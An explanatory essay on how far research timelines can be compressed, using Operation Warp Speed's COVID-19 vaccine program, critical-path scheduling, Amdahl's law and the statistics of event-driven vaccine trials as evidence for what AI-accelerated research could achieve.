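# Operation Warp Speed and Wartime Crash Programs as Evidence on How Far Research Timelines Can Be Compressed

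## How a research program can be shortened

A crash program accepts much higher cost and risk to finish research and production sooner. The best-known examples are from the Second World War, when the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and Allied laboratories developed radar, and from 2020, when the US government's Operation Warp Speed paid for the development of COVID-19 vaccines. These programs are evidence about how much faster research could go if AI systems did most of the thinking while experiments, construction and human decisions still took time.

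Three COVID-19 vaccines had emergency authorization or a similar approval 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, according to McKinsey's *Vaccine development and the two-hour marathon*, while new drugs since 2000 had taken about ten years on average to go from clinical testing to approval. Cells still grew at their normal rate in 2020, just as reactors had run at theirs in 1944, and trial volunteers caught the virus only as fast as the epidemic spread. So a good part of the usual ten years must have been time that biology and physics did not require.

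### Elapsed time and the critical path

Elapsed time is the calendar time from the start of a program to its result, and it can be far longer than the time spent working. In peer review, for example, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, cite a study in which review took 17 weeks, although reviewers spend only about six hours per round. Finding a willing reviewer a month earlier would therefore save a month, while doubling a reviewer's speed would save only about three hours per round.

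Planners identify which delays matter by finding the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Kelley and Walker (1959) set out the method in *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling* after developing it for the chemical company DuPont. The planner lists every job, estimates its duration and notes which other jobs must finish before it can start. The planner then works forward to find the earliest each job can start, which is when the last of the jobs it depends on can finish, and backward from the end date to find the latest each job can finish without delaying the project. If the time available for a job equals its duration, the job is critical, and any delay to it delays the whole project. Any other job has some slack, which Kelley and Walker called float, and speeding it up does not bring the end date forward. Their diagrams also counted deliveries of materials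 and the authorization of funds as jobs, so a late budget approval could delay a project just as late construction work could.

Their first live test was the construction of a $10 million chemical plant. Only about a tenth of the jobs were critical, meaning that they set the completion date. Only seven of the 156 deliveries were critical, and DuPont's ordinary schedulers had overlooked three of them. The computed schedule was two months shorter than the authorized duration at no extra cost. Cutting another two months would have added 1% to direct costs, because the extra money would have gone only to the critical jobs. Kelley and Walker thought a manager without the diagram would have called such a cut impossible, then quoted an enormous price and rushed every job. DuPont did not run the project on the test team's schedule, so these savings were only calculated. Savings also get harder to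 find as a project gets shorter, because each cut brings more jobs onto the critical path. They also depend on having enough workers. One schedule called for 27 mechanics when only 8 were available, and fitting the work to 8 lengthened the critical path by about a fifth.

Some of the time on a critical path is spent waiting for a physical, biological or epidemic process, and extra people cannot directly shorten that wait. One of the eight biomedical researchers whom Hebenstreit and colleagues surveyed gave the example of measuring an effect three months after an intervention. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points to mouse colonies that take many months to breed to the right genotype, and to disease models that give a first reading only once the animals have aged.

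Institutional time is the time a program spends waiting for funding, contracts, permissions, reviews and decisions. Blekhman estimates that a grant takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics approval takes an average of between 50 and 138 days in the literature that Hebenstreit and colleagues collected. Companies without expedited review took an average of 17 months to move from mid-sized Phase II trials to large Phase III trials, according to a 2021 Tufts study cited in a sponsored article in Clinical Trials Arena. Companies do work in that gap, such as analyzing data and designing the next trial, but more staff or an earlier start could shorten it.

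### Ways to save time

In *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application*, Hanney, Wooding and colleagues (2020) drew on their earlier case studies of medical research to name four ways to reduce delay: more resources, parallel work, working at risk and better processes. They added a fifth in response to the pandemic, technologies that developers can quickly adapt to a new disease. Sorting the methods by their effect on the critical path gives a slightly longer list.

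A research program can be shortened by running steps at the same time instead of in sequence, so that the shorter step no longer adds to the total time. Vaccine developers usually take one step at a time, pausing between steps to analyze data or check the manufacturing process. In *Developing Covid-19 Vaccines at Pandemic Speed* (2020), Lurie, Saville and colleagues proposed running many of these steps together, so that the first human trials of a vaccine technology already used in humans might proceed alongside animal tests. The drawback is that the later step begins before all the results of the earlier one are in. In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Overlapping Development Activities* (1999), a statistical study of 140 electronics projects, overlap helped more where teams could resolve their uncertainty early.

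Many steps in a research program could overlap long before it is prudent to overlap them. Programs do so through at-risk investment, which means spending money on a later step before they know from the earlier one whether it will be needed. Companies have good reasons to wait. Late trials cost more than early ones, and Hanney and colleagues report that about 90% of vaccine candidates fail during development. Lurie and colleagues estimate that manufacturing capacity can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that builds it before trial results are in may lose all of that money. If a government pays for the factory, the company no longer has to wait, but the vaccine is no more likely to work. Hanney and colleagues distinguish this financial risk from the safety risk to volunteers and patients. In the research they reviewed, HIV/AIDS drugs had the shortest development times, and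 the US regulator had let companies apply for approval of those drugs before completing large-scale human trials.

If nobody knows which method will work, a program can pursue parallel approaches, trying several methods at once. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* (Scherer, 1966) gives the example of ten approaches, each with a 20% chance of success and each lasting one period. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, whether the team runs them together or in turn. Running them in turn and stopping at the first success takes about four and a half periods on average and costs about as much as four and a half approaches. Running all ten together takes one period but costs slightly more than twice as much.

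General Bernard Schriever, who headed the US Air Force's ballistic missile program, denied that there was a trade-off between speed and cost and insisted that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was sometimes right. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) recounts an example by the economist Richard Nelson in which the Air Force wants a new fighter and cannot tell in advance which designs will be easy to finish. Building one prototype leads to an expected 58 months and $90 million. Building two side by side leads to 50.8 months and $88 million, because a second prototype makes it likelier that at least one will be easy to complete. Scherer added an option that Nelson had left out, which is to build one prototype, drop it if it is poor and try another, up to three. That plan takes longest, at 65.7 months, but costs least, at $80.4 million. *The Economics of Parallel R and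 D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) judged parallel work most worthwhile when the advance is large, the uncertainty is considerable and a prototype costs little compared with the whole system. Each additional approach tends to add less benefit than the one before.

A program can also save time by waiting less for funding and approvals. Hanney and colleagues found that successful medical projects often contain delays that look inexplicable in hindsight, and they trace them to queues for funding, ethics approval and other decisions. In 2020, COVID-19 vaccines went to the front of these queues. Such priority speeds up one project by making others wait, though lockdowns had already halted much other research. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue for everyone, but it would cost money.

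Experiments themselves can go faster, but not every reported speedup comes from a shorter experiment. One robotic chemistry system that Hebenstreit and colleagues describe made 20 compounds in 72 hours instead of 120. Another carried out 688 experiments in eight days by handling 16 samples in parallel, which raised throughput without much changing how long each reaction took. The startup Capable announced a laboratory that goes from drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman attributes this speed to an in-house animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby, so a good part of the saving came from reducing institutional delays.

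Reducing the number of experiments a program needs can also shorten it. Thomas Edison reportedly tested 1,600 materials for his lamp filament. If each attempt has a one in five chance of working, a team trying them one at a time needs five attempts on average. A better theory that raises the chance to one in two reduces the average to two. Cognitive labor, which includes reading, designing, calculating and planning, may therefore save time even when it cannot make an experiment run faster, for example by making a second three-month experiment unnecessary.

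Finally, a program can take less time if more is known when it starts, though the time spent on the earlier research is not counted in its length. Lurie and colleagues note that manufacturers produced an H1N1 influenza vaccine fairly quickly because influenza vaccine technology was mature and regulators had already decided to license such a vaccine under their rules for strain changes. The University of Oxford's Jenner Institute was working on a vaccine for MERS, a related coronavirus, before COVID-19 appeared.

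### Amdahl's law and a ten-year program

How much a program gains from any of these methods depends on what remains. Amdahl (1967), a computer designer at IBM, made the point about machines with many processors. Housekeeping of data took up about 40% of the instructions that computers executed, and it seemed to have to run in sequence. A special design might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third. Adding processors for the rest could then never raise the speed by more than five to seven times. His paper contains no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

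speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a share p of the original time is accelerated by a factor s, the overall speedup stays below 1/(1 − p), however large s becomes. If 40% of the work goes 90 times faster, as in an example from Duraisamy's *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025), the whole goes only about 1.65 times faster.

Take an invented ten-year program with 3 years of thinking, 4 of trials, 2 of building and 1 of decisions, all in series.

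| Change to the program | Years left | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.0 |
| Thinking goes ten times faster | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| Thinking is instant | 7 | 1.4 |
| Thinking is instant and building overlaps with trials | 5 | 2.0 |
| As above, and decisions are instant | 4 | 2.5 |
| As above, and trials take 2 years | 2 | 5.0 |
| As above, but trials take 1 year | 2 | 5.0 |

Instant thinking removes three years and leaves seven. Thinking ten times faster achieves most of that gain, and making it instant saves less than four more months. Overlapping the building with the trials removes two more years, even though the building takes as long as before. Amdahl's formula does not account for this saving because it assumes that the steps run in series, so one has to return to the critical path. The last row shows how that path can change. Once trials take no longer than building, faster trials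 save no time until someone also speeds up the building.

As the rest of a project speeds up, a fixed wait takes up a larger share of the total time. Hebenstreit and colleagues worked through a hypothetical 36-month project that included a three-month biological wait. Speeding up the thinking a hundredfold and the other laboratory work 25-fold cut the project to 3.6 months and raised the wait's share from 8% to 83%.

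Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected to how people used the formula. His group at Sandia National Laboratories had a machine with 1,024 processors and programs in which 0.4 to 0.8% of the work was serial. Amdahl's law would allow speedups of roughly 110 to 200. The group measured more than 1,000, because it let the problems grow with the machine instead of running the same problem in less time. Researchers who can draw on more thinking may likewise take on harder questions in the same number of years. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the distinction to AI agents, which in its model help people get through more routine problems without finishing a novel one much sooner. A crash program has a fixed target, such as a working vaccine, so Amdahl's law is the better guide to its finishing date. Its weakness here is that it takes the four years of trials as given, when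 good thinking might have made some of them unnecessary.

### Start dates and baselines

A speedup compares two durations, and both depend on when the clock starts, which might be at the idea, the funding or the first experiment. Pronker, Weenen and colleagues (2013), in *Risk in Vaccine Research and Development Quantified*, estimate that the average vaccine takes 10.71 years, counted from the preclinical phase. *The Promises of Speeding Up* gives ten to fifteen years from the discovery of the pathogen to the first authorized vaccination, and *Controlled Human Infections As a Tool to Reduce Uncertainty* gives averages between 8 and 18.5 years. The COVID-19 vaccines took 11 months, so that last range alone implies a speedup of between about 9 and 20 times.

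The 11 months are open to the same doubt. They start with the publication of the genetic sequence in January 2020, but Hanney and colleagues call the starting point of research "always problematic" and mention one scientist who had worked on coronavirus vaccines since 2003. Counted from that year, the first authorizations took about 17 years, the figure often quoted for moving medical research from laboratory to patient. A 2003 start is surely too early, since the human trials and manufacturing of these vaccines all lay ahead in 2020, but the sequence date leaves out the earlier work the developers built on. The fairest comparison uses the same two milestones for both programs, which McKinsey's does not quite do. Its ten-year average starts with clinical testing and its 11 months start earlier, which makes the speedup look smaller than it was. But the 11 months mostly end at emergency authorization,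 which requires less evidence than full approval, and this makes the speedup look larger.

The baseline needs equal care. It can be the average of past programs, the best earlier performance or the schedule managers would otherwise have followed, though such schedules often contain padding. Kelley and Walker suspected that their two free months at the chemical plant came partly from errors or buffers in the original estimate. Hebenstreit and colleagues add that a robot looks much faster when compared with one person processing samples one at a time than with a well-equipped laboratory, and that a project can still be slow even if its design step is quick.

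For each crash program, we therefore need to ask which parts of the critical path were eliminated, how, and at what cost, and which parts remained despite all the money and talent available. Answering this requires a definite starting point and a definite baseline for comparison.

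## COVID-19 vaccines under Operation Warp Speed

Chinese scientists posted the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first emergency use authorization (EUA) for a COVID-19 vaccine 336 days later, on 11 December. The US company Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech developed the vaccine. A second vaccine, from the US company Moderna, followed a week later. *Operation Warp Speed and the Countermeasures Acceleration Group* (Hall and Packard, 2022) gives the previous record as the mumps vaccine, which took more than four years. The first COVID-19 vaccine took less than a quarter of that time.

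### From sequence to authorization

Both vaccines consist of messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, wrapped in tiny fat particles. The recipient's cells use these instructions to make the spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, and the immune system learns to recognize it. Developers could therefore start from the virus's published genetic sequence without growing any virus. Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) settled their vaccine's sequence on 13 January, and the first volunteer had received a dose by 16 March, according to *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines*. Both vaccines entered their final trials on 27 July, according to the review *SARS-CoV-2* for Moderna's vaccine and BioNTech's *Project Lightspeed* for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine.

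| Stretch (kind of time) | Moderna | Pfizer-BioNTech | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design (thinking) | 10–13 January: 3 days | 10–27 January: 17 days | Find a target on the virus, then a candidate vaccine |
| Preparation for human trials (laboratory work, manufacturing) | 13 January–16 March: 63 days | 27 January–23 April: 87 days | Finish animal studies first; a protein vaccine can need over a year |
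| Early trials (trial) | 16 March–27 July: 133 days | 23 April–27 July: 95 days | Mostly one phase at a time, with months of review between |
| Final trial and authorization (trial, then decision) | 27 July–18 December: 144 days | 27 July–11 December: 137 days | Six months of safety follow-up, then full FDA review |
| Total | 343 days | 336 days | More than four years at best |

BioNTech's first 17 days end on the date it formally started its program, so they include the decision to start as well as design work. Moderna's design took less than 1% of its total time. The period from first injection to authorization made up about four fifths of Moderna's schedule and more than two thirds of Pfizer-BioNTech's. Part of that period was spent waiting for enough trial participants to fall ill.

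Some design questions, including the choice of candidate and dose, had to wait for human data. BioNTech took four candidates into early trials and chose its lead only in July, after evaluating the early results (BioNTech, 2020). One company told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, that it had no time to find the lowest effective dose, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021). It picked a tolerable dose with the best chance of working and accepted that it might use more vaccine per person than necessary. That could have reduced the number of people vaccinated when doses later ran short.

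Much of the time saved came from shortening the gaps between steps. One company told GAO that it would normally spend six months reviewing Phase II data before starting Phase III, but this time took three weeks. Companies also overlapped their trial phases, and at least half of those in the program began human trials before finishing certain animal studies. Data from earlier vaccines that used the same technology also saved time. One company already had more than ten animal toxicology studies of its technology, none of which had raised a safety concern, so it did not run separate ones for COVID-19.

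Manufacturing has no separate row after the first injections because it ran alongside the trials, but it still affected the end date. Companies had to give the FDA both trial results and data from validation batches, which show that a plant can make the product consistently. De Notaristefani (2022), who coordinated manufacturing for the program, writes in *Operation Warp Speed* that this requirement put manufacturing "squarely on the critical path" in the fall of 2020. If so, a faster final trial might have brought authorization forward only to the date when the manufacturing data were ready.

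### What the government paid for

The Departments of Defense and of Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, a former head of research at the drug company GSK, led it with General Gustave Perna, an army logistics commander. The goal was 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021.

The usual figure for the program's cost is about $18 billion, which D'Souza and Snyder take from Bloomberg News in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. Totals depend on the date. GAO counted about $13 billion in commitments by the end of 2020, and its *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) counted at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Around $10 billion came from an emergency spending law. Officials moved much of the rest from other health programs, including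 $6 billion from the national stockpile of medical supplies and $700 million from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

Advisers disagreed about how many vaccines to support. Some wanted as many as possible, to raise the odds that one would work, while others feared that the program would divide its attention among too many. The second group won, de Notaristefani recalls, and the program chose two candidates from each of three technologies. These were mRNA; viral vectors, which use a harmless virus to carry the gene for the spike protein into cells; and protein vaccines, which contain the spike protein itself and an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Candidates also had to be able to enter Phase III between July and November 2020, and their makers had to be able to produce more than 100 million doses by mid-2021.

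| Company | Technology | First production award, for 100 million doses | Position in late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorized 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorized 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Viral vector | $1.0 billion | Authorized 27 February 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | First Phase III results out, no US application |
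| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | UK results out, none yet from the US trial |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Phase II under way |

The contracts divided the risk differently. Pfizer agreed to a price of $19.50 a dose and would receive nothing until the FDA authorized the vaccine and the doses arrived. Moderna received $430 million in April 2020, mainly for trials and development. Its August production contract paid it for meeting milestones, whether or not its vaccine was authorized, and added $3 a dose if authorization came by the end of January. The other four companies also received development money and milestone payments. In BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed’s successes, limitations and lessons* (2021), Slaoui said the government carried 80% or 100% of the financial risk for these five companies.

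A large enough purchase order would also attract companies, but D'Souza and Snyder use an example to show that paying for attempts can cost the government less. Five companies must each spend $1 billion, and their chances of success are 50%, 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If the government pays only for success, the company with a 10% chance needs a $10 billion reward to break even on average. An average of 1.5 companies would succeed, so offering every winner that reward would cost an expected $15 billion. Paying all five companies' costs directly would come to $5 billion, but a company whose costs are covered has less reason to finish the job. Covering 85% of the costs directly and leaving the rest to a reward for success would cost an expected $6.5 billion.

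The money let companies prepare factories before they had trial results. The program wanted enough capacity for each vaccine to supply the whole US population on its own, but the country lacked that capacity for the four viral vector and protein vaccines. The government had two unfinished plants, begun some years earlier for defense against biological threats, but they lacked most of their equipment and had no organization to run them. The program equipped these plants and found others, ending up with five for the four vaccines. Pfizer and Moderna had already started building their own capacity, and mRNA plants take less time to build than plants with conventional bioreactors.

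The government could speed up deliveries of equipment and supplies by requiring suppliers to fill its contractors' orders first. By December 2020 it had used this power, under the Defense Production Act, to give priority ratings to 18 supply contracts. One plant was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for items that before the pandemic had shipped within a week. Officials also dealt with smaller delays one at a time. When a convoy carrying oversize ventilation units to a factory had to stop over Labor Day weekend, they arranged police escorts and permits in four states, which avoided a three-day delay to the start-up.

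These methods had drawbacks. By March 2021 the priority ratings were starting to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. De Notaristefani found hiring and training the hardest to speed up. In March 2021 military personnel were still doing quality-control work at Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor, because the company had not yet hired enough people. Contamination later ruined vaccine there.

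### Correlated failure and the choice of candidates

Scherer's ten parallel approaches, each with a 20% chance of working, had an 89% chance of at least one success only because their failures were independent. Vaccines that use the same technology may all fail for the same reason. D'Souza and Snyder show how much this matters using estimates from other economists' model of 20 leading candidates. In that model, a candidate can fail because no COVID-19 vaccine works, because its technology fails, or because the candidate itself fails even though its technology works.

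The four most promising candidates each had a 29% chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 0.29)<sup>4</sup> = 75%.

But three of the four used inactivated (killed) virus, an older method. The chance fell to 63% once the model allowed for shared failures.

To see why, suppose a technology has a 50% chance of suiting the virus, and that if it does, each vaccine using it has a 58% chance of working. Each vaccine then has a 29% chance overall. Three independent vaccines with that chance would give a 64% chance of at least one success. Three that share the technology would give only 0.5 × (1 − 0.42<sup>3</sup>), or 46%, because half the time the technology doesn't suit the virus and all three fail.

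The four candidates with the highest individual chances of success are therefore not the best set of four. When D'Souza and Snyder replace one of the three inactivated-virus vaccines with the leading mRNA candidate, the chance of at least one success rises from 63% to 66%, even though the mRNA vaccine's own chance is only 22%. If a working vaccine is worth $1 trillion, that increase of three percentage points is worth $30 billion, more than the whole program cost.

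The estimates depend on expert guesses about mRNA technology, which had never produced a licensed vaccine. Some skeptics put its chances close to zero. The same reasoning could justify a larger program. In 2020 a group of economists called for $70 billion to support 15 to 20 candidates, even though the last few each added less than half a percentage point to the chance of success. Under Warp Speed, candidates that used the same technology did tend to have similar results. Both mRNA vaccines succeeded within a week of each other, and the two protein vaccines were the furthest behind, but six candidates are too few to test the model.

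### What the program inherited and what it added

When the government announced Warp Speed on 15 May, Moderna had been testing its vaccine in people for two months and BioNTech for three weeks. Earlier federal money had helped, including Moderna's April award, but Warp Speed was not the reason the vaccines were designed and first injected so quickly.

That speed came largely from earlier research. The spike protein changes shape when the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if it shows the immune system the shape from before fusion. Scientists studying the MERS virus had found that two small changes to its spike protein held it in that shape. They made the same changes to the new virus's spike within a day of seeing its sequence, without first testing the result. The Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines both use this stabilized spike, according to *mRNA vaccines against viral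 pathogens*, a 2026 review.

Work on mRNA went back even further. *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines* describes several decades of research before the first human trial, in 2015, of an influenza vaccine that delivered mRNA in fat particles. In 2013, the Defense Department's research agency awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million to develop its mRNA technology. Moderna could finish its design in three days because other people had spent years on the difficult parts. But earlier work did not guarantee speed. Sanofi's candidate, which used the technology of one of the company's existing flu vaccines, was the slowest of the six.

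The program's contribution from May onward is harder to isolate. Pfizer offers a partial comparison because it refused US development money, ran its own trials and made the vaccine in its own plants. It began its final trial on the same day as Moderna and received authorization a week earlier. Evidently, a large company with a good candidate did not need government research funding to finish in 2020.

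Pfizer also had help from Warp Speed, so its vaccine can't serve as a comparison case without the program. Before the final trial began, the government promised to buy $1.95 billion worth of the vaccine. It also gave Pfizer's supply orders priority and helped with distribution. Slaoui said that the program's contribution to Pfizer was "90%" the financial incentive to take the risk. Pfizer would also benefit from any rule that the FDA relaxed for all companies. Pfizer's chief executive has suggested that the company was never part of the program, while Slaoui had reason to stress the government's role. Neither man's account shows what Pfizer would have done without the government's order.

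Moderna is more likely to have needed help. D'Souza and Snyder doubt that a firm of its size could have quickly raised enough money for both the large trials and the factories. The program also organized trial sites, ordered raw materials and imported machinery for Moderna.

Deliveries give a rough measure of what the development money achieved. In the four weeks to 27 March 2021, the government distributed about 11.0 million Pfizer doses a week, 8.9 million from Moderna and 1.2 million from Janssen. Moderna and Janssen, which had taken development money, supplied just under half of the total. If they had dropped out and Pfizer had carried on as before, the first authorization would have come on the same day, but the country would have had about half as much vaccine that month. Moderna might have found other investors, so this is probably near the upper end of the money's effect, unless the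 purchase order also made Pfizer faster.

### Missed dose targets and late candidates

At the White House announcement in May, Slaoui called a vaccine by the end of the year "very credible" and predicted "a few hundred million doses" by then. A vaccine did arrive by the end of the year, but with only about a tenth of the doses he had predicted. Officials lowered the target as the year went on. In September, President Trump promised 100 million doses, according to BioSpace's *Operation Warp Speed Slow to Ramp Up COVID-19 Vaccine Distribution*. In November, Health Secretary Alex Azar spoke of 40 million, and the program later settled on 20 million, according to the watchdog group American Oversight.

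De Notaristefani counted about 30 million doses that had shipped or were ready to ship at the end of December. States and other recipients had received about 14 million, and health workers had given just over 3 million, according to Axios' *U.S. set to end 2020 with just over 3 million vaccine doses* (2020). GAO's *Vaccine Distribution, Supply Chain, Testing Still Present Challenges in Federal Pandemic Response* (2021) gives slightly lower figures of 12.4 million distributed and 2.8 million given as of 30 December.

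When authorization came, the plants were still starting up and the schedule had left little time to build up stock. Output rose from an average of 8 million doses a week up to mid-February to 24 million a week from late February, and manufacturers had released 226 million doses by 29 March. The May forecast was therefore too high by a factor of ten, but production was only about three months behind it. When production is growing this fast, a short delay at the start removes most of the doses expected by a fixed date.

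Giving the injections was a separate problem. Slaoui said vaccinations were running two to three times below plan in January. The program had shipped doses to the addresses that states chose and assumed that each hospital would use what it ordered. Many state and local officials did not know how many doses were coming or when, and hospitals were treating a winter surge of patients. Before vaccinations began, the CDC had made about $340 million available to states and other jurisdictions to prepare for them, a small fraction of what the federal government had committed to vaccines. Health workers had given less than a quarter of distributed doses by the end of December but more than four fifths by late March.

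Three of the six candidates arrived too late for the first vaccination campaign. Disappointing early trial results held up Sanofi's large-scale manufacturing, and the company began another Phase II trial in February 2021. Novavax had not finished scaling up and validating its manufacturing by the start of that month. AstraZeneca had Phase III results by late March but had not applied for US authorization. Hall and Packard report that all three vaccines were still in development at the end of 2021 for possible use as boosters, in children or abroad. The three companies' first production awards came to $4.6 billion, more than half of the total for all six. Nobody knew in mid-2020 which candidates would be late, so some spending on late ones was unavoidable in a program that backed several at once.

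### Lives and money saved

D'Souza and Snyder cite an estimate that Warp Speed's vaccines saved 140,000 American lives within six months and brought nearly $2 trillion in economic benefits. Hall and Packard, who worked in the program, cite an estimate of 1.1 million deaths and 10.3 million hospitalizations averted by November 2021. The second estimate covers a longer period and includes treatments as well as vaccines, which partly explains why it is higher.

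Both estimates seem to credit the program with everything its products achieved, which is too generous if Pfizer, at least, would have produced a vaccine anyway. Because the program's purpose was speed, the value of having vaccine sooner is a more useful figure. D'Souza and Snyder give one based on the economic model behind their portfolio example. If at-risk investment made Warp Speed's manufacturing capacity available three months earlier, it reduced the harm from the pandemic in the United States by $390 billion. With about twice the capacity, which was optimal in the model, the benefit would have been $560 billion.

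The three months are an assumption, since nobody can observe when the factories would have opened without the program. But the conclusion does not depend heavily on it. If the benefit is proportional to the time saved, opening the factories one week earlier would have been worth about $30 billion, still more than the program cost.

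## Why the vaccine trials had to wait for infections

Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech both began their final trials on 27 July 2020, and nobody knew whether either vaccine worked until November. Researchers had to wait for enough participants to catch COVID-19 in their ordinary lives. The length of the wait depended on how fast the virus was spreading and on the trial's size, location and statistical design.

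### How an event-driven trial works

Researchers randomly assign healthy volunteers to receive either the vaccine or a placebo, an injection with no vaccine in it. In a double-blind trial, neither the volunteers nor the staff know who received the vaccine, so people in both groups should behave alike and run the same risk of infection. The volunteers then go home. Anyone who develops symptoms takes a test, and each positive result adds one case to the total. *Rapid Development of an Integrated Network Infrastructure* (Mena Lora, Long and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants in most of the Warp Speed trials kept electronic diaries, which helped staff spot symptoms and test people early.

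Illnesses in the first weeks do not count, because the vaccine has not yet had time to work. Moderna gave two doses 28 days apart and counted cases only from 14 days after the second. Once the total reaches a preset number, an independent board finds out how many cases came from each arm. With arms of equal size, vaccine efficacy (VE) is roughly

VE = 1 − (cases in the vaccine arm ÷ cases in the placebo arm).

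In an event-driven trial, researchers analyze the results after a set number of cases because they estimate efficacy by comparing cases in the vaccine and placebo groups. If none of 30,000 participants falls ill, they can't estimate efficacy, however long the trial runs. An analysis on a fixed date might come when there were still too few cases to judge, or long after there were enough.

### Why about 150 cases

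The FDA wanted a COVID-19 vaccine to be at least 50% effective. Because chance affects any estimate, trial designers also wanted to be confident that the true efficacy was above 30%. Mena Lora and colleagues report that each Warp Speed trial needed about 150 cases to meet these standards. *A platform trial design for preventive vaccines against Marburg virus* (Longini, Yang and colleagues, 2022) uses the same number for trials against Marburg, a relative of Ebola. By its calculation, 150 cases give a 90% chance of ruling out an efficacy of 30% or less if the true efficacy is 60%.

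The number follows from how cases divide between the two arms. If a vaccine has efficacy VE, its arm has on average 1 − VE cases for every case in the placebo arm, so its share of all cases is (1 − VE)/(2 − VE). Out of 150 cases, the vaccine arm would have about 62 if efficacy were 30%, 50 if it were 50%, and 43 if it were 60%. These counts typically vary by about six in either direction by chance. If a vaccine passes with 50 or fewer cases in its arm, the 30% vaccine would pass only about one time in 40, and the 60% vaccine about nine times in ten.

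With only 50 cases, the weak vaccine would average about 21 cases in the vaccine arm and the good one about 14, and chance would move each count by three or more. Any limit on vaccine-arm cases strict enough to exclude the weak vaccine would also reject the good one about half the time.

### How long the cases take to arrive

Ignoring the time for enrollment and dosing, the wait is

t = D / [(N/2) × r × (2 − VE)]

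where D is the number of cases needed, N the number of participants and r the monthly attack rate, the share of the placebo arm that falls ill each month. The placebo arm produces (N/2) × r cases a month and the vaccine arm produces 1 − VE times as many, which together make 2 − VE times the placebo arm's number.

Longini and colleagues assumed an attack rate of 1% over six months, or 1 in 600 a month. At that rate, a trial with 30,000 participants, half of them given a placebo, would have 25 cases a month in the placebo arm. The vaccine arm would add ten a month if efficacy were 60%, but only about one if it were 95%.

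| Cases needed | Monthly attack rate | Wait at 60% efficacy | Wait at 95% efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 600 | 4.3 months | 5.7 months |
| 150 | 1 in 300 | 2.1 months | 2.9 months |
| 53 | 1 in 600 | 1.5 months | 2.0 months |

Doubling either the infection rate or the number of participants halves the wait. A more effective vaccine makes the wait for any given number of cases longer, because fewer people fall ill, but a trial needs fewer than 150 cases to show that a very effective vaccine works.

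Designers therefore schedule one or two early analyses. They require a higher estimated efficacy at these than at the final analysis, because each extra analysis gives a weak vaccine another chance to pass by luck. In the Marburg design, the estimate must reach 80% at 50 cases or 59% at 100, compared with 50% at the end. Moderna's rules required 74% at 53 cases and 57% at 106, according to BioPharma Dive.

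Observed efficacy reaches 74% at 53 cases only if no more than about 11 of them are in the vaccine arm. A vaccine with 95% efficacy would average two or three cases in that arm and would almost certainly pass at this point, which comes after two months in the example above. A vaccine with 60% efficacy would average 15, and its trial would usually have to continue, perhaps for the full 4.3 months. The trial of an excellent vaccine can therefore finish in half the time of a mediocre one's, even though cases accumulate more slowly.

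### The results in 2020

Moderna had expected its first analysis in late November, but infections in the United States surged and the trial passed the 53 cases it needed early. When the monitoring board reported on 15 November, it had analyzed 95 cases, 90 in the placebo arm and 5 in the vaccine arm. NIH (2020) reported an efficacy of 94.5%. All 11 severe cases were in the placebo arm. Pfizer and BioNTech had announced an efficacy of more than 90% a few days earlier.

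The planners of the Warp Speed trials had expected to reach 150 cases about six months after enrollment began. Moderna had its answer in 111 days because of a surge in infections, which was also killing people outside the trial. Dosing and the build-up of immunity took at least 42 of those days, since even a volunteer who received the first injection on 27 July could not count as a case before 7 September. The 90 placebo cases must therefore have occurred within ten weeks, which implies a monthly attack rate of more than 1 in 400.

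A surge in infections gives a trial its result sooner, whether or not the vaccine works. *Safety and efficacy of the intranasal spray SARS-CoV-2 vaccine dNS1-RBD* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of a nasal COVID-19 vaccine with about 31,000 participants in four countries. The team planned an early analysis at 75 cases and a final one at 150. Omicron infections rose so fast that the trial passed 150 cases before the team could do the early analysis. Efficacy was 28.2%, just below the 30% that the vaccine needed to exceed.

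### Outbreaks with too few cases

If an outbreak is small, a trial may never record enough infections to finish. Guinea confirmed one case of Marburg virus disease in August 2021 and found no others. Longini and colleagues concede that their trial design would not work unless future outbreaks were much larger than most on record. They propose letting one trial collect cases over several outbreaks, which could take years.

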